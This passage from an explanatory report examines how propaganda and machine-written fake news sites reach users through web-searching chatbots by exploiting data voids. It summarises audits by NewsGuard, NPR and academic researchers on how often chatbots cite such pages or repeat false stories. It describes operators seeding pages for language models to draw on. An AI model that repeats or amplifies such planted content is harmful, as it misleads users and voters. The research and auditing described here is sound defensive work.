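A page that nobody visits can still reach people through a chatbot, and some operators, such as the Israeli-funded Hanover Institute, already prepare their pages for language models. A chatbot with web search turns a question into search queries, fetches some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them, which the user may read without ever opening the pages. One fake newspaper has little influence on the answer if many reliable outlets have covered the subject, but it may supply most of the answer if almost nobody else has.

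Researchers call gaps in reliable coverage data voids, and *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propagandists exploit them. An invented event creates such a gap because honest journalists have no reason to debunk it until the story has spread. A working paper by Wack, cited in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), supports this account. It found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

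### How often chatbots cite machine-written pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos, who also measured Pangram's miss rate, put 712 questions in English to ChatGPT (with web search on), Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions covered politics (175), health (257) and the environment (280). Real users had typed the political and health questions into similar tools in the spring of 2025. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could retrieve the text of 19,154, and Pangram labelled 3,056 of those (about 16 per cent) as AI-generated.

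Correcting for the machine-written text that Pangram misses gives 18 to 29 per cent, depending on the miss rate assumed. The systems differed widely:

| System | Cited pages labelled AI, all subjects | Political pages cited | Of these, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 1,586 | 352 (22%) |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 1,179 | 101 (9%) |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 1,168 | 60 (5%) |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 1,686 | 79 (5%) |

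The political percentages are somewhat low, because they count pages whose text the researchers could not retrieve as if Pangram had cleared them.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the AI-labelled pages against any list of hidden networks, and the websites with the most such pages included Reddit, US government sites and the Times of India. Their results therefore do not show that a sixth of chatbots' sources are fake news sites. Their more relevant finding is that chatbots cite many obscure websites, with 59.1 per cent of the cited domains appearing only once. This gives a little-known site a much better chance of appearing in an answer than its traffic would suggest.

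### How often chatbots repeat false stories

In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from Dougan's network. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that each chatbot received 57 prompts, three per story: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who openly wanted disinformation.

In the results reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 181 of the 570 chatbot answers (31.75 per cent) repeated the false story, 29 of them with a warning. Another 245 debunked it, and in 144 cases the chatbot declined to answer. The 31.75 per cent figure overstates the risk to a curious voter, since a third of the prompts deliberately asked for disinformation. A leading question also contains the falsehood, so a chatbot could repeat it without drawing on any of the sites.

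NewsGuard then turned the exercise into a regular audit covering all kinds of false claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of responses in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, according to The Decoder, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, with non-answers falling from 31 per cent to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent, so about half of the overall increase came from answering more questions. The share of responses that debunked the claim also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent.

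NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026. The public summary of the next edition, which covered May 2026, gives no rate. In August 2026, Lin and Blachez's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed on pro-China claims 24 per cent of the time, and seven Chinese chatbots 53 per cent of the time. Both rates count refusals as failures, and refusals explain most of the difference between the two groups.

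In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran the test closest to ordinary use. They asked six popular chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

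NPR also put the questions to search engines. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Microsoft replied that it encourages users to check sources, and Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use. Google is probably right that they are rare, but data voids are also most likely for rare questions.

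A chatbot can give a fake site's claim the authority of a real publication. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had promoted a video that impersonated Le Point. Meta AI did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

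NPR checked the links in the answers against several databases of state-aligned media, including Recorded Future's and the French government's. Chatbots cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them. Anthropic's Claude cited them more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. Anthropic replied that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint. Euronews also reported that month that chatbots were citing a Russian outlet under EU sanctions (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026).

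### Opinions and votes

None of these studies measured votes. The experiments show that an article can change what people say they believe just after reading it, but the researchers chose the article and made sure people read it. Outside a survey, the effect depends on how many people see the article.

Combining the two gives a generous estimate of the effect of direct visits. Suppose the 3.7% of people who visited a pink slime site in 2020 had all read the same false claim there, and it had raised their agreement by 23 percentage points, as the original propaganda did in 2021. Agreement in the whole population would then rise by 0.037 × 23, or about 0.85 points. The real effect must have been much smaller, because visitors read different articles on different subjects. Believing one false claim also rarely decides how someone votes.

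People tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses how AI could exploit this by rewording one message many times. A voter who sees a story on a website, in a relative's post and in a chatbot's answer may believe it more than the single-article experiments suggest.

The yacht story could affect policy without first persuading the public, because some members of Congress, who vote on aid to Ukraine, repeated it. A false story that persuades a few legislators could matter more than one read by thousands of ordinary people. But those members may already have opposed the aid, so their repeating the story is not evidence that it changed anyone's vote.
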